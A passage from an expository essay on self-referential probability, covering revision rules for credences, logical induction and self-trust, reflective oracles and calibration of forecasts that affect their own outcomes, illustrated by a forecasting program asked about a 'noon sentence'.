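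From the first revision on, the credence in π is always 0 or 1. "Either 0 or 1" is a closed property, so the credence at ω must also be 0 or 1, but the rule allows both. If it is 0, the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, and if it is 1, the sequence continues 0, 1, 0.

Campbell-Moore acknowledges that 1/2 might seem a better summary of the alternation, and describes a weaker rule that produces it. The rule uses a generalized limit, called a Banach limit, which doesn't change when we drop the first term of a sequence. Dropping the first term of 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so both sequences must have the same limit. They add up to 1 at every stage, so their limits sum to 1 and each is 1/2. But a credence of 1/2 makes π false, so the credence at ω + 1 is 0 and the alternation starts again.

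The next revision undoes every verdict on π, at both finite and limit stages, so there is no special reason to treat any one stage as the right one. For other sentences, infinitely many choices are acceptable at each limit stage. The proof that an acceptable choice exists relies on the axiom of choice, so it provides no method for making one. Under the stronger rule, limit stages also have the defect familiar from McGee's theorem, in which the reasoner is certain of each claim in an infinite list and also certain that they are not all true.

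### Why each step looks like an improvement

Revision can be justified in terms of accuracy. Let W be the total weight of the worlds where a sentence is true, given the reasoner's present credences. If the reasoner holds those truth values fixed while comparing candidate credences, as in the third of Campbell-Moore's ways of scoring a credence in π, then W has the lowest expected Brier penalty, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The revision rule gives the sentence this same credence, so each revision minimizes estimated inaccuracy from the reasoner's present state. Campbell-Moore proves this for any finite set of sentences whose truth doesn't depend on credences outside the set, and for every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the penalties for individual sentences. Campbell-Moore hopes that the result extends to the whole language.

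This explains why the reasoner keeps revising its credence, but it doesn't show that the reasoner should. With a credence of 0.3 in π, the reasoner's penalty is 0.49. Each later credence, 1 or 0, looks perfect before the reasoner adopts it but has a penalty of 1 afterward. A reasoner that always adopts the credence that looks best is therefore as wrong as possible about π from the first revision on, and would have done better by staying at 0.3.

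### Counting how often a sentence is true

A less drastic rule sets the new credence in a sentence to the share of stages so far at which the sentence was true. Campbell-Moore takes this rule from a 2012 paper by Hannes Leitgeb. Applied to π from a credence of 0, it gives:

| Stage | Credence in π | π at this stage | Share of true stages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | 1/1 |
| 1 | 1 | false | 1/2 |
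| 2 | 1/2 | false | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | true | 2/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | false | 2/5 |
| 5 | 2/5 | true | 3/6 |
| 6 | 1/2 | false | 3/7 |
| 7 | 3/7 | true | 4/8 |

The share in each row is the credence in the next. From stage 2 on, the credence is exactly 1/2 at even stages and slightly lower at odd ones, and the gap shrinks toward zero. At stage 101 the credence is 50/101, or about 0.495. The starting guess hardly matters, since a start of 1 leads to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. (Logical inductors, which learn probabilities for mathematical sentences, behave similarly.)

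The share rule moves in the same direction as the accuracy rule, but less far. If xₙ is the credence at stage n, and tₙ is 1 if the sentence is true at that stage and 0 if it is false, then

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{t_n - x_n}{n+1}.$$

The accuracy rule would move the credence all the way to tₙ. The share rule's steps keep shrinking, so the credence in π ends up close to the threshold instead of jumping across it, and the penalty approaches 0.25. The share rule also helps Alice in the gradual version of her promotion, if she averages the chances so far. She moves from 0.3 to 0.7, then to (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, and stays there.

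At finite stages the table matches Campbell-Moore's published definition, but the definition continues past them. The credence at ω must be 1/2, because the earlier credences converge to it. The count then starts again. Since π is false at ω, the share at ω + 1 is 0 out of 1, and the credences that follow are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. Every sentence's credence is 0 or 1 just after a limit stage, whatever it was before. Campbell-Moore thinks a better definition should be able to avoid this.

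A later version, *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019), differs more from the table. It revises only which sentences are true, then measures how often each sentence was true. Its formal language has a word for truth but none for probability, so it can't express π, and the measured frequencies never affect the sequence. The example closest to π is the ordinary liar, which is true at every second stage.

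Even this simple alternation does not automatically have a frequency of 1/2, because the liar would be always true or always false in a sample of only even-numbered stages. Campbell-Moore and colleagues take finite samples of stages, together with a rule for which collections of samples count as "enough". If the rule favors samples made of long unbroken runs, a sentence A and the claim that A is true have the same probability. *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (Leitgeb 2008) had already shown that this equality is consistent for degrees of belief, as long as they need not be countably additive. Given this equality, the liar has probability 1/2, because it is equivalent to the claim that it is not true, so its probability p must equal 1 − p.

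The share of stages at which a sentence has been true doesn't always settle. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence that is true when its probability is below 0.4, false when its probability is above 0.6, and otherwise keeps its truth value from the previous stage. Its share rises past 0.6 and falls below 0.4 over and over, forever. Each swing takes about half as many stages as have gone before, so the swings slow down but don't shrink.

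How such a frequency relates to belief is also unclear. In the frequency versions the weather is fixed throughout, so "It will rain" is true at every stage or at none, and its frequency can't be 0.4. Campbell-Moore and colleagues call their values semantic probabilities and deny that they are degrees of belief. They suggest, though, that degrees of belief might have to be weighted averages of semantic probabilities, so that a reasoner who knew the liar's value would have a credence of 1/2 in the liar. This seems reasonable, since that credence doesn't change whether the liar is true. But a credence of 1/2 in π makes π false, and a reasoner who knows it has that credence can work this out.

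### What the axioms allow

Revision also shows that a set of axioms for credences about credences is consistent. The axioms in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, by Cieśliński and colleagues, require the following:

- Probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and follow the usual rules for "not" and "or".
- A purely mathematical statement has probability 1 exactly if it is true.
- Whatever the system proves has probability 1, including statements about probability.

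To show that the axioms are consistent, Cieśliński and colleagues start with the guess that nothing is true and revise it through all the finite stages. They collect the sentences that stay true from some stage on, then extend the collection until it contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation. Sentences in the collection get probability 1 and the rest get 0. The rule about proofs doesn't introduce a contradiction, because if a sentence stays true from some stage on, the claim that it is true holds from the next stage on.

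These axioms prove no mathematical theorems beyond those of the background mathematics. Adding countable additivity yields new theorems but also makes the system ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues reject the stronger system for this inconsistency and recommend the finitely additive one as a basis for studying disputed principles.

Few principles of self-knowledge can be added to it as axioms. One that can is that if a reasoner is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A. Adding the similar principle that a reasoner is right whenever it is certain that its credence in A is below 1 leads to a contradiction. So does adding Reflection for present credences, which van Fraassen thought uncontroversial. Under that principle, one's credence in A, conditional on one's credence in A being r, is r. Let λ again be equivalent to "The credence in λ is below 1".

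1. On the supposition that C(λ) = 1, λ is false, so its credence on that supposition is 0. Reflection requires 1. The supposition must therefore have probability 0.
2. The supposition is equivalent to not-λ, so C(λ) = 1.
3. We have now proved that C(λ) = 1, so this claim has probability 1. But by step 1 it has probability 0.

If λ is about tomorrow's credence instead, the same steps don't produce a contradiction. Step 1 shows that the reasoner gives probability 0 to having credence 1 in λ tomorrow, while steps 2 and 3 show that it is certain of having credence 1 today. So a reasoner with Reflection among its axioms can never be certain that its credences will stay the same. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024), the journal version of the paper, proves that this holds even if the reasoner's credences will in fact not change.

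Revision gives up very little logic compared with the other responses. Every sentence is true or false at each stage, "π or not π" has probability 1, and equivalent sentences have equal credences. Ranges of probability give up some of these properties, and Caie's rule gives up more. In exchange, Kripke's construction reaches a state that needs no further revision, and Caie's rule names particular credences to adopt. Revision does neither for π. That seems acceptable in a theory of how sentences like π behave, but someone who has to state a credence at a particular time needs more.

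### A program that reads its last answer

Suppose the forecasting program writes a draft figure for the noon sentence every minute during the morning. Each time, it reads its previous draft, works out whether the sentence would be true if it published that figure, and writes 1 if it would and 0 if it wouldn't. Whichever draft it publishes at noon will be completely wrong.

The developer might set the program to stop once two successive drafts differ by less than 0.001. For the actor's audition, starting from 0, the program stops after eleven revisions, at about 0.467, but for the noon sentence it never stops.

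If the program uses the share rule instead, it stops at stage 501 with a figure of 250/501, just under 1/2. The noon sentence is then true and the penalty is about 0.25, close to the lowest that a single figure can get. But the test no longer measures whether the figure has settled. At stage n the share can move by at most 1/(n + 1), so the test is sure to stop the program soon after stage 1,000 whatever the question, even though the share for the thermostat sentence could still move from 0.4 to 0.6 over the next 500 stages.

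A better test is to check for repeated drafts. If each draft depends only on the previous one and the program rounds to three decimal places, there are only 1,001 possible drafts, so one must recur within 1,001 revisions. After that the program repeats the same cycle forever. Campbell-Moore and colleagues mention a similar result for truth. Under Herzberger's limit rule, every sentence eventually falls into a repeating pattern, and one might as well stop after a single round. A cycle of one draft is a fixed point (up to rounding), and the program can publish it. For the noon sentence, the drafts alternate between 0 and 1, so the developer can see that the question undermines its own answers.

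The average over that cycle is 1/2, but it describes the sentence only indirectly, through the drafts. In the morning, someone who knew that the program would publish a draft from a randomly chosen minute could correctly give the noon sentence a credence of 1/2, because half of the drafts would make it true. If they also knew which minute it would be, their credence should be 0 or 1. If the program published the average instead, the noon sentence would be false.

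## Learning to predict one's own probabilities by logical induction

Under the share rule, the credence in π ends up near 1/2 because each revision moves it less than the one before. A logical inductor also approaches 1/2, but it has no special rule for sentences like π. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues require only that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from a reasoner's probabilities while risking a limited amount. They prove that a program can meet this condition, and that any such program will approach coherence, knowledge of its own credences and trust in its later ones.

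The approach starts from uncertainty about calculations. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But a program that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give a 7 a probability of about 10%. In the morning, the forecasting program likewise hasn't yet calculated its noon figure.

### Probabilities as prices

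Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. For each sentence φ, the market sells a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a slow proof-searching program adds theorems to a public list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

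A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices. It is efficient if the time it needs to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader can profit without determining which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility.

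We judge a trader by valuing its holdings under every assignment of truth values that fits the current list. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem reaches the list on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader may still win a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as its winnings have some upper limit.

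### Why the orders must be continuous

Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader who buys χ below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more would profit at any price. To prevent this, the definition requires the size of every order to vary continuously with prices. A trader may buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order steadily in between, so that it trades nothing at 50 cents. In effect, traders can see prices only with limited precision.

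If another trader always buys a fifth of a share of χ, the two orders cancel at 50.2 cents, the price at which the first trader sells a fifth of a share. χ is false at that price, so the second trader loses about 10 cents and the first gains the same amount. The second trader can't do this forever, because the algorithm gives every trader a budget.

### The algorithm

Each day, the algorithm combines many traders into one and then sets prices that this combined trader can hardly profit from.

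1. It lists all efficient traders in a fixed order and includes the first n of them on day n.
2. It makes versions of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It reduces each version's orders so that no remaining possibility could make it lose more than its budget.
3. It adds up the orders, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can then never lose more than $2 in total.
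4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule that adds to each price in a list the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative, then replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. This rule is continuous, so the theorem guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares that cost the full dollar and sells only shares with a price of zero, so it can't gain. The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough.

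The combined trader's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. That version has a fixed weight in the combined trader, so the combined trader's gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

Similar arguments show that prices improve over time. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time, so every price must converge. The limiting prices are coherent, because traders could exploit any lasting violation of the axioms. Prices also become accurate before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying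 cheap shares in the theorems and waiting for the proofs.

### Learning about its own prices

The market is itself a program, so arithmetic can express claims about its prices, and a long enough calculation settles each of them. The self-knowledge theorem concerns any efficiently written series of sentences φₙ, an interval from a to b, and efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. It states that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

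- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the market gives "Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval from a − δₙ to b + δₙ, the market gives the same claim a probability below εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δₙ of a or b. This resembles the self-knowledge in the 2013 theorem. But here the probabilities come from the program's own code, which is possible because a logical inductor is coherent only in the limit. On day n, it can still be unsure what its own calculation for that day produces.

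Now let χₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) is below p", for some fraction p between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call the following result paradox resistance:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\chi_n) = p.$$

To see why, take p = 0.8 and suppose that prices were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. On each of those days χₙ would be true, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof-searching program to confirm the price, and then collect $1, gaining at least 25 cents. If the trader held only one unsettled share at a time, it would never risk more than a dollar, and its gains would grow without limit. Similarly, if prices were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could gain at least 85 cents each time by selling. Both cases are impossible in a logical inductor, so the price eventually stays between 75 and 85 cents. The same argument works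 for any narrower range around 80 cents.

These traders must also reduce their orders continuously to zero as the price approaches p. The proof lets them do so over a price range of only 1/n, which shows that the gap between the price and p eventually becomes much smaller than 1/n. χₙ is false if the price is exactly p and true if it is slightly below p. No efficient trader can find an exploitable pattern in whether χₙ is true. For p = 0.8, the share of true sentences so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges to 80%.

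A better score is possible. When 80% of the sentences are true, prices near 0.8 have an average Brier penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A reasoner that always gave 0.799 would make every sentence true and have a penalty of only about 0.04. Caie's rule would favor a figure just below 0.8 if we considered χₙ without its negation. But a market can't keep its price at 79.9 cents, because a trader would buy a true sentence every day and gain 20.1 cents on each. So being unexploitable can prevent a reasoner from improving its score by influencing which sentences are true. For the noon sentence, the two approaches score about the same, because with p = 1/2 the penalty is close to 0.25 either way.

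### Expecting its later prices

To discuss what the market expects its later prices to be, Garrabrant and colleagues define its expectation of any quantity X between 0 and 1 that a calculation determines:

$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}).$$

Suppose that on day 4 the market assigns probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to X being above 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Its expectation of X is the average of these probabilities, 2.4/4 = 0.6. The more familiar method would multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results. But if the market's probabilities don't yet reflect that X has only one value, the probabilities of the possible values might sum to more than 1, and the resulting expectation could also exceed 1.

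Let f(n) be a day later than n, chosen by a rule that is not too hard to compute. For any efficiently written series of quantities Xₙ, the theorem on expected future expectations states that

$$E_n(X_n) \approx E_n(\text{“}E_{f(n)}(X_n)\text{”}),$$

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. The corresponding result for sentences is that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the price that the market expects φₙ to have on day f(n).

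The reason is again that a trader could otherwise profit. Suppose a share of φ costs 60 cents today, while a share that pays the later price of φ costs 70 cents. A trader buys the first and sells the second. By the later day, the market prices the two almost equally, so the trader can reverse both trades and keep about 10 cents. In a logical inductor, such differences must therefore shrink to zero.

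This is the averaged form of Reflection, which a reasoner can satisfy even if it expects its later self to be certain and always wrong.

### The self-trust inequality

A stronger theorem rules out this kind of later self. It replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight that changes gradually. Let w(x) be 0 when x is at most p and 1 when x is at least p + δ, and let it rise in a straight line in between. Write 1(φ) for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, with x standing for the later price P_{f(n)}(φₙ),

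$$E_n(\text{“}1(\varphi_n)\cdot w(x)\text{”}) \gtrsim p \cdot E_n(\text{“}w(x)\text{”}).$$

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side shrinks to zero over time. The values of p and δ may change from day to day. Dividing both sides by the expected weight shows roughly that, conditional on its later price being above p, the market gives φₙ a probability of at least p. Suppose the later self is always certain and always wrong, and take p = 0.9 and a small δ. The later price is 1 only when φₙ is false, so the left side is 0. If this happens in half of the cases, the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the inequality fails, so a logical inductor can't keep expecting such a later self.

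Why doesn't the noon sentence N refute the theorem? The market learns that the noon price will be extremely close to 0.5 but not which side of 0.5 it will be on. Its long-run expectations are approximately these:

| Condition on the noon price | Expected weight of the condition | Expected weight if N is true, otherwise 0 | Lowest value that trust permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40, gradual over 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
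| Above 0.48, gradual over 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Above 0.50, gradual over 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 0.50, sharp | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the sharp condition fails, because it separates prices just below 0.5 from prices at or just above it, and this reveals whether N is true. A gradual condition gives prices on the two sides of 0.5 almost the same weight, so it reveals almost nothing. Given that the noon price will be exactly 0.5, the market assigns N a probability near 0, but given only that the noon price will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns N a probability of about 0.5. The market can therefore trust its later prices in general and still predict that they will be poor guides to sentences like N.

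### Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

Formal proof systems can't have even this much self-trust. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a consistent, sufficiently strong system proves "If A is provable in this system, then A is true", it must also prove A. So the system can prove that statement only for claims that it can also prove. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system proves the statement about A, and add "A is false" as an axiom. The extended system can then prove that the original system doesn't prove A, and therefore that adding the axiom causes no contradiction. This proves the extended system's consistency within that system, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The original system must therefore prove A.

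Logical inductors must obey Löb's theorem too, but they can learn from experience to trust a proof system. If arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the long run, because the axioms don't settle the question. An inductor that works from the axioms of arithmetic can also learn to trust a stronger system, such as standard set theory, in the same limited way. This partly addresses the worry about weaker successors that motivated the 2013 theorem, although an AI would have only a high probability, not a proof, that its successor is sound.

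*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as an alternative to all-or-nothing proof search in programs such as FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If the search runs out of time, it provides no further information about what the other program is likely to do, whereas a logical inductor would still have a probability to act on.

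### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices for the first million days can be arbitrary. In the algorithm above, each day's price list contains only finitely many sentences, and all others have a price of 0. A sentence and its negation can therefore both have probability 0 early on, which is incoherent.

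We also can't calculate in general how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 100%. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. Then we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a price that is below a threshold after that threshold's day. If the sentence is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 100%, so we eventually find a price that is too low. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can compute these waiting times.

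The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To check one list of prices for 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of truth values, about 10³⁰, and it may have to try a huge number of lists. It can't concentrate on the questions that matter to its user. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of the computation a task requires. These objections show that the theorems can't certify any particular forecast, but they don't undermine the more modest conclusion that a computable reasoner can learn about its own probabilities without contradiction.

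*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Its agent faces a long series of choices and considers hypotheses about which option to take and what reward will follow. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted. The theory covers agents whose environment predicts them, as when several agents reason about one another.

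### Reflective oracles

Another approach gives stronger guarantees but relies on an idealized device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can make random choices and consult the same oracle. In the simplest case, the question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below the threshold and may answer at random if the two are equal.

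Suppose a program asks an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability were above 1/2, the answer would be yes and it would never output 1. If its probability were below 1/2, the answer would be no and it would always output 1. So the probability must be 1/2, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. Because the oracle's answer is random, the program can have a chance between 0 and 1 of outputting 1, whereas a sentence with a definite truth value, such as π, can't have an intermediate chance of being true.

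Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that uses a reflective oracle to forecast a sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor combines many hypotheses about the source of the sequence and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The oracle lets programs use the predictor's own forecasts to construct further hypotheses, which the predictor also considers. Kusum proves that the total advantage of any such hypothesis over the predictor, measured by the logarithmic score, cannot exceed a fixed bound on any sequence. The bound depends on the length of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. Kusum also derives a form of calibration that holds on every sequence.

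*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an inductor that consults a reflective oracle about itself. The oracle's answers must match what the inductor computes after consulting it, and a fixed-point argument, like the one for market prices, shows that a consistent pair exists. The limit on total error is more informative than a guarantee about the distant future, but no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. The paper also extends the idea to learning among several agents.

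### Smaller traders for language models

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses only the traders from the logical induction algorithm. They bet against a language model's probabilities for a small number of logically related claims, such as a claim and its negation or the same question in two formats. Checking a large set of probabilities for complete coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Limiting each trader to a fixed number of claims makes the check manageable.

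In tests on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the models' probabilities were already close to coherent within a single question format. But traders could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing formats or betting on a claim and its negation. Training against the traders reduced the possible profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities. When Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration, the training met every criterion set in advance without making the model less accurate at its tasks.

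The largest model had almost no measurable incoherence after training, but it was nearly certain about most of the claims. Coherence alone is weak evidence of good judgment, since a model that assigns every claim a probability of 0 or 1 can be perfectly coherent and often wrong. The traders didn't bet on claims about the model's own probabilities, so the experiments don't test how it would respond to the noon sentence. They do show that developers can use traders to improve coherence without running a logical inductor.

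### The noon program as a logical inductor

Suppose the forecasting program is a logical inductor that updates its prices every morning and again at noon, and that users ask about a new noon sentence each day. The theorems don't guarantee a sensible answer the first time, or the hundredth. In the long run, though, the program's answers each morning will approach these:

| Question in the morning | Answer |
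|---|---|
| How probable is today's noon sentence? | 0.5 |
| How probable is it that the noon figure will be between 0.49 and 0.51? | 1 |
| What noon figure do you expect, on average? | 0.5 |
| How probable is the noon sentence, supposing that the noon figure is at least 1/2? | 0 |

The program might publish 0.499999 at noon one day, which makes the sentence true, and 0.500001 at noon the next, which makes it false. A figure so close to 0.5 correctly describes how hard the question is for the program, but it doesn't help a user who wants the answer. If the developer adds each published figure to the program's list of established facts, the program can learn to move to 0 or 1 soon after noon.

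Rounding the published prices wouldn't make the sentence predictable. Suppose the program rounds to two decimal places, so that an internal price of 0.495 or more is published as 0.50 or higher. The noon sentence is then true exactly when the internal price is below 0.495. By the same theorem, the internal price approaches 0.495, and the published price switches between 0.49 and 0.50 in a way that no efficient trader can exploit.

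## When a forecast that changes its own outcome can be calibrated

Whether a logical inductor's forecasts about noon sentences count as calibrated depends on how finely we sort them. Suppose users ask it about a new noon sentence every day. Its probabilities approach 1/2, and the share of the sentences that are true keeps returning to about 1/2, so "50%" looks like a good forecast when we group all the days together. If we instead separate the days when its probability was below 1/2 from the rest, the sentence was true on every day in the first group and false on every day in the second.

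### Dawid's dilemma and Oakes's proof

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. This applies to any group of days the forecaster can pick out before learning their outcomes, such as all days with a forecast near 30%.

Suppose a forecaster names a temperature every day that they think tomorrow's high has a 50% chance of exceeding. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the high exceeds the named temperature on 80% of days for years, the forecaster has to regard this as an astonishing coincidence, because each day's forecast already took all past results into account. For the same reason, the forecaster would be incoherent to change a 30% forecast to 20% because only 20%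 of their past 30% forecasts came true. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so Dawid doubted that rationality always requires coherence.

Joseph Kadane was less troubled in a published comment. He argued that coherence only makes beliefs consistent with one another, so someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. He also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about the long run.

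The dilemma would disappear if some coherent forecaster were calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid thought this "doubtful, although not impossible". Oakes (1985) proved it impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Suppose the chance of rain is x + 1/2 after a forecast x of at most 1/2, and 1 − x after any higher forecast. No forecast then equals the chance it produces. A forecast of 0.3, for example, makes the chance 0.8, so it rains on about 80% of the days with that forecast, and a forecast of 0.8 makes the chance 0.2. A forecaster calibrated on every sequence would have to be calibrated on sequences produced this way too, even though real weather doesn't behave like this.

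Dawid published a simpler example in the same year, which Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, uses to introduce the problem. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, exactly as if someone asked about a noon sentence every day. No forecaster whose method determines a single figure each day can be calibrated on this sequence:

- On days with a forecast below 1/2, every outcome is 1. The average outcome exceeds the average forecast by more than 1/2.
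- On days with a forecast of at least 1/2, every outcome is 0. The average forecast exceeds the average outcome by at least 1/2.
- At least one of these groups grows without limit, and the gap in that group never falls below 1/2.

The philosopher Gordon Belot calls the property that fails here high-low calibration, and notes that almost any interesting notion of calibration implies it. More computing power wouldn't help the program, though an outsider with a copy of it could forecast the same sequence perfectly. Dawid proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that two sequences of forecasts that both pass a sufficiently strict calibration test on the same outcomes must eventually agree. So the program could pass only if its forecasts approached the outsider's 0s and 1s, but publishing those forecasts would make them wrong.

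Without sorting, calibration is easy but almost useless. Vovk describes a forecaster who publishes 1/2 on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome. For the noon sentences, this gives forecasts of 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every forecast after the first is completely wrong, yet the running total of the forecasts stays within 1/2 of the number of true sentences.

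### Calibration with blurred groups

One solution is to give each forecast a weight that falls smoothly with its distance from 1/2, instead of sorting forecasts by whether they are below 1/2. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 then count almost equally, and about half of the claims with these forecasts, taken together, can be true.

Vovk shows that a forecaster can always pass such tests. Before each forecast, a skeptic announces a bet whose size S(p) varies continuously with the forecast p. The skeptic then gains S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster publishes that p and the skeptic gains nothing. Otherwise S has the same sign everywhere, and the forecaster publishes 1 if S is positive and 0 if it is negative. In both cases the skeptic's gain can't be positive, even if the published forecast affects y. This is a simple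 version, for one claim at a time, of how a logical inductor sets its prices.

### Random forecasts and what the opponent must not see

The other solution keeps sharp groups but makes the forecasts random. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. For any forecaster that can't randomize, some sequence of outcomes will leave it miscalibrated, but randomizing lets a forecaster bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies.

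Carvajal's *Statistical Calibration* simplifies a later proof of Foster's that uses a theorem about repeated games. The mechanism is easiest to see if forecasts are whole percentages. For each percentage, the program keeps a running error, the number of true claims that received that forecast minus the number expected. This error can't be negative for 0% or positive for 100%. So either some percentage has an error of zero and the program publishes that percentage, or the error is positive at one percentage and negative at the next one up.

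Suppose the error is +3 for 49% and −6 for 50%. The program publishes 49% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. If the claim is true, publishing 49% moves its error 0.51 further from zero, and publishing 50% moves its error 0.50 closer to zero. Weighting each change by its probability and the size of the existing error gives a harm of 2/3 × 3 × 0.51 = 1.02 and a benefit of 1/3 × 6 × 0.50 = 1.00. If the claim is false, publishing 49% gives a benefit of 0.98 and publishing 50% a harm of 1.00. Harm and benefit almost cancel either way, so over many days the errors stay small compared with the number of forecasts. Forecasting in steps smaller than one percentage point reduces the remaining error.

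The outcome may depend on the program's code, its records and the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, but it must not depend on the random draw. If it does, the claim can be true whenever the program publishes 49% and false whenever it publishes 50%, so both errors grow. The same happens with the noon sentence, because its truth depends on the published figure. Random forecasts would help with a slightly different claim, such as "This program is more likely than not to publish a figure below 1/2 at noon", because the program's probabilities settle whether that claim is true before the draw.

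### A program that does the opposite of its prediction

The reflective oracles behind some of the idealized predictors in the previous section also depend on hidden randomness. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them to solve a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each might try to simulate the other, and neither simulation would finish. If they could predict each other perfectly, one of them would always do better by changing its choice.

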